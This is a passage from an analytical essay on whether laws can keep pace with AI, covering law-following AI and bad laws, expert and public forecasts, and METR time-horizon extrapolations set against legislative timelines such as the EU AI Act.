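The most serious objection to law-following AI is that it would also carry out bad laws. AI systems that followed the law as written would probably have obeyed Hitler's government after the Enabling Act, as most German officials and judges did, and none of these systems would have hidden a neighbour or warned a friend.

Kolt and colleagues accept much of this. They write that a well-designed system must not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. Other cases are harder, such as a tax law that mainly hurts a minority too weak to change it through elections. If each AI system chose which laws to obey, the law would no longer apply equally to everyone, and the systems' developers would in effect decide which laws counted. As one answer, Kolt and colleagues consider holding AI to international human rights law when national law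 violates it. But somebody would still have to decide what human rights law requires in a given case, and a government determined to misuse AI would want to make that decision itself.

Strictly obeying ordinary laws can also do harm. Kolt and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that never breaks the speed limit, even in a medical emergency. Legislators write many rules assuming that people will sometimes break them and that officials will sometimes choose not to enforce them.

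Part of the objection weakens if we separate obeying the law from enforcing it. A developer could build an agent that never breaks the law but leaves arrests, evictions and similar acts of force to people. Such an agent would refuse a minister's illegal orders, which is all O'Keefe's proposal needs, but it would not have to carry out every legal one. Kolt and colleagues likewise call legal alignment a lower bound, to which developers should add other protections. Even then, law-following AI protects people mainly against a leader who has to break the law, and much less against one who controls the legislature and can change the law.

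### What experts expect

Experts' answers depend heavily on how researchers word the question. In autumn 2023, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences, about 15% of those they contacted. Together the respondents gave even odds that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, 13 years earlier than in a similar survey a year before. But the even-odds date was 2116 for a closely related question about when machines would be able to do every occupation. A legislature that relied on the second answer would expect to have 69 more years to prepare than one that relied on the first.

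In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, began regularly surveying a panel of several hundred experts. It asked them to divide their confidence among scenarios for 2030. In the results it published that November, the experts gave an average 23% chance to a rapid scenario, in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. They gave an average 28% chance to a slow scenario, in which AI remains a useful assistant.

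Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, expects faster progress. On 25 November 2026 he put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 above 50% and provisionally estimated it at 65%, according to *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (Digg, November 2026). By minimal AGI he means an artificial agent that can do the kinds of mental work people can typically do. He knows the technology well, but he is one person and works for a company that sells it. He deserves some credit for consistency, because he named 2028 as roughly his even-odds date more than a decade earlier, when few researchers agreed.

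Recent forecasts of what AI can do have tended to be too cautious. In a 2022 tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely it was that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts said 8.6% on average, and forecasters with excellent records on other subjects said 2.3%. AI reached the standard in July 2025. On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher now at METR, predicted that by the end of the year the best model would manage software tasks that take a person about 24 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) explains that seven weeks later a new model had already reached about 12 hours, up from about five, and her forecast looked much too conservative.

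Some predictions about AI's effect on jobs have instead expected change too soon. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would do better within five years. Software did become good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists. Forecasters who underestimated how quickly AI would improve may have made the same mistake as those who overestimated how quickly hospitals would change: they didn't separate when AI gains an ability from when people adopt it.

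Cotra has since made a much bolder extrapolation from a study METR published in November 2026 of how much AI was speeding up AI progress at Anthropic. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) reads the study as showing that progress there is already twice as fast as it would be without AI's help. If that acceleration compounds, she writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. Anthropic had said only that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for a doubling. The public version of the study leaves out much of the evidence at Anthropic's request, so outsiders can't check Cotra's reading. A doubling in the speed of progress would be more worrying than the engineers' reports that Cunningham and colleagues relied on, because individual engineers can become much more productive without progress speeding up as much.

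None of these experts had to predict what a parliament or court would do. Their forecasts are useful for estimating how much time institutions might have to adapt, but expertise in language models does not make someone good at predicting how the US Senate will act.

### What the public expects

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026), 64% of US adults said so, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was moving too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) compares five surveys, including one by Quinnipiac University in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (Ipsos, 2026) found more excitement in Asia and Latin America and more nervousness in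 Europe and North America across the 32 countries it covered, which is one reason to expect these regions' laws to differ.

These polls are better evidence of what people want than of what will happen. Someone who tells a pollster that AI is developing too fast may still vote on the price of petrol, and AI does not seem to have decided many races in November 2026 outside some local contests. But the polls give legislators a reason to act, and they show agreement across parties, which is unusual on a technical subject.

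Legislators who are flooded with mail can also use polls to gauge public opinion, because the pollster chooses whom to ask. Cheap online polls are losing that advantage. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood built an AI respondent that passed 99.8% of the checks such surveys use to catch bots. AP-NORC recruits its panel mainly by sampling home addresses, which costs more but makes it much harder for software to join.

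### How much AI improves while a law is pending

METR's best-known measure, the time horizon, allows a rough estimate of the gap between AI and lawmaking. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that shows how success falls as tasks get longer. A model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a two-hour horizon should succeed about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that the horizon is not the time the AI itself takes, which is usually several times shorter.

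From 2019 to 2025, the best models' horizon doubled about every seven months, according to a methods note by METR (2026). The EU's AI Act took 39 months from proposal to entry into force. At that rate:

39 ÷ 7 ≈ 5.6 doublings, and 2^5.6 ≈ 48

So AI could handle tasks about 48 times as long by the time such a law took effect. METR's newest rate is faster. After Kinniment and colleagues updated the measure in November 2026, Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reported a doubling about every 3.6 months:

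39 ÷ 3.6 ≈ 10.8 doublings, and 2^10.8 ≈ 1,800

| Process | Months | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, proposal to entry into force | 39 | 48-fold | 1,800-fold |
| California's SB 53, introduction to effect | 12 | 3.3-fold | 10-fold |
| EU delay of its high-risk duties | 8 | 2.2-fold | 4.7-fold |
| China's rules for generative AI | 4 | 1.5-fold | 2.2-fold |

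Faisal also reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, or 40 hours. If a legislature began work on a law in December 2026 and needed 39 months, the law would take effect in March 2030. By then, AI could do tasks that take a person about a year at the older rate of progress, or about 36 years at the newer rate, assuming 2,000 working hours a year.

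The 36-year figure is a reason to distrust the extrapolation. It requires a trend observed over a few years to continue for more than three years, and METR cannot time a person on a task that would fill a career. Small errors in the doubling time also compound. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data with more realistic assumptions about human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10%. That is reassuring for the trend, but a 10% change in the 3.6-month doubling time would move the 1,800-fold estimate to about 900-fold or about 4,200-fold.

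The estimates for single models are less certain than the trend. METR's January 2026 set had 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, and the human times for 26 of them were estimated rather than measured. In March, METR (2026) suggested that correcting for errors in human times might lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, but it could not rule out a reduction of anywhere from zero to 60%.

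### Why task length is a poor measure of pressure on institutions

*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that two-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This means a 48-fold increase in task length does not make AI 48 times as capable, and some of the doublings that took place while the EU was debating its law may have required little improvement in capability.

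METR's tasks are also tidier than most work, such as advising a minister, because they come with clear instructions and a computer can usually check the result. The November update added some tasks that call for judgement, and the models did badly on them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff, who scored them, found none useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. This matters for institutions because much of what judges and legislators do can't be checked against a correct answer.

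AI performs much worse on work inside AI companies than on tests. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares figures from OpenAI and Google with projections from METR's measure, using the stricter standard of 80% success. The projection for September 2026 was 26.7 hours, 133 times the roughly 12 minutes OpenAI had found on its own research tasks. Naam acknowledges possible objections, including that some of the companies' tasks may have been impossible and that Anthropic, which has not published comparable data, may be ahead. Even if he overstates the gap tenfold, the length of test tasks that AI can complete is a poor guide to how much work a ministry could hand over.

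An AI ability also puts little pressure on institutions until people use it. If ministries and firms take years to adopt new systems, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, the rules that govern them may have longer to adjust than the doublings suggest.

Many laws need no update. A rule that makes a company pay for harm it carelessly causes works the same way whether its software can handle ten-minute tasks or ten-week ones, as long as a court can find the company. But a rule that lists particular technologies may be out of date before it takes effect. The calculation treats both rules as equally late, so it is better evidence of the danger of writing narrow rules than of the speed of parliaments.

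Task length can also understate the pressure on institutions. When GPT-3 drafted the letters to the state legislators in 2020, its time horizon on METR's measure was only seconds. It could barely program, but elected officials answered its letters. AI-drafted court filings also burdened judges long before any model could do a week of a lawyer's work, because the filings only had to be plausible and cheap to produce.
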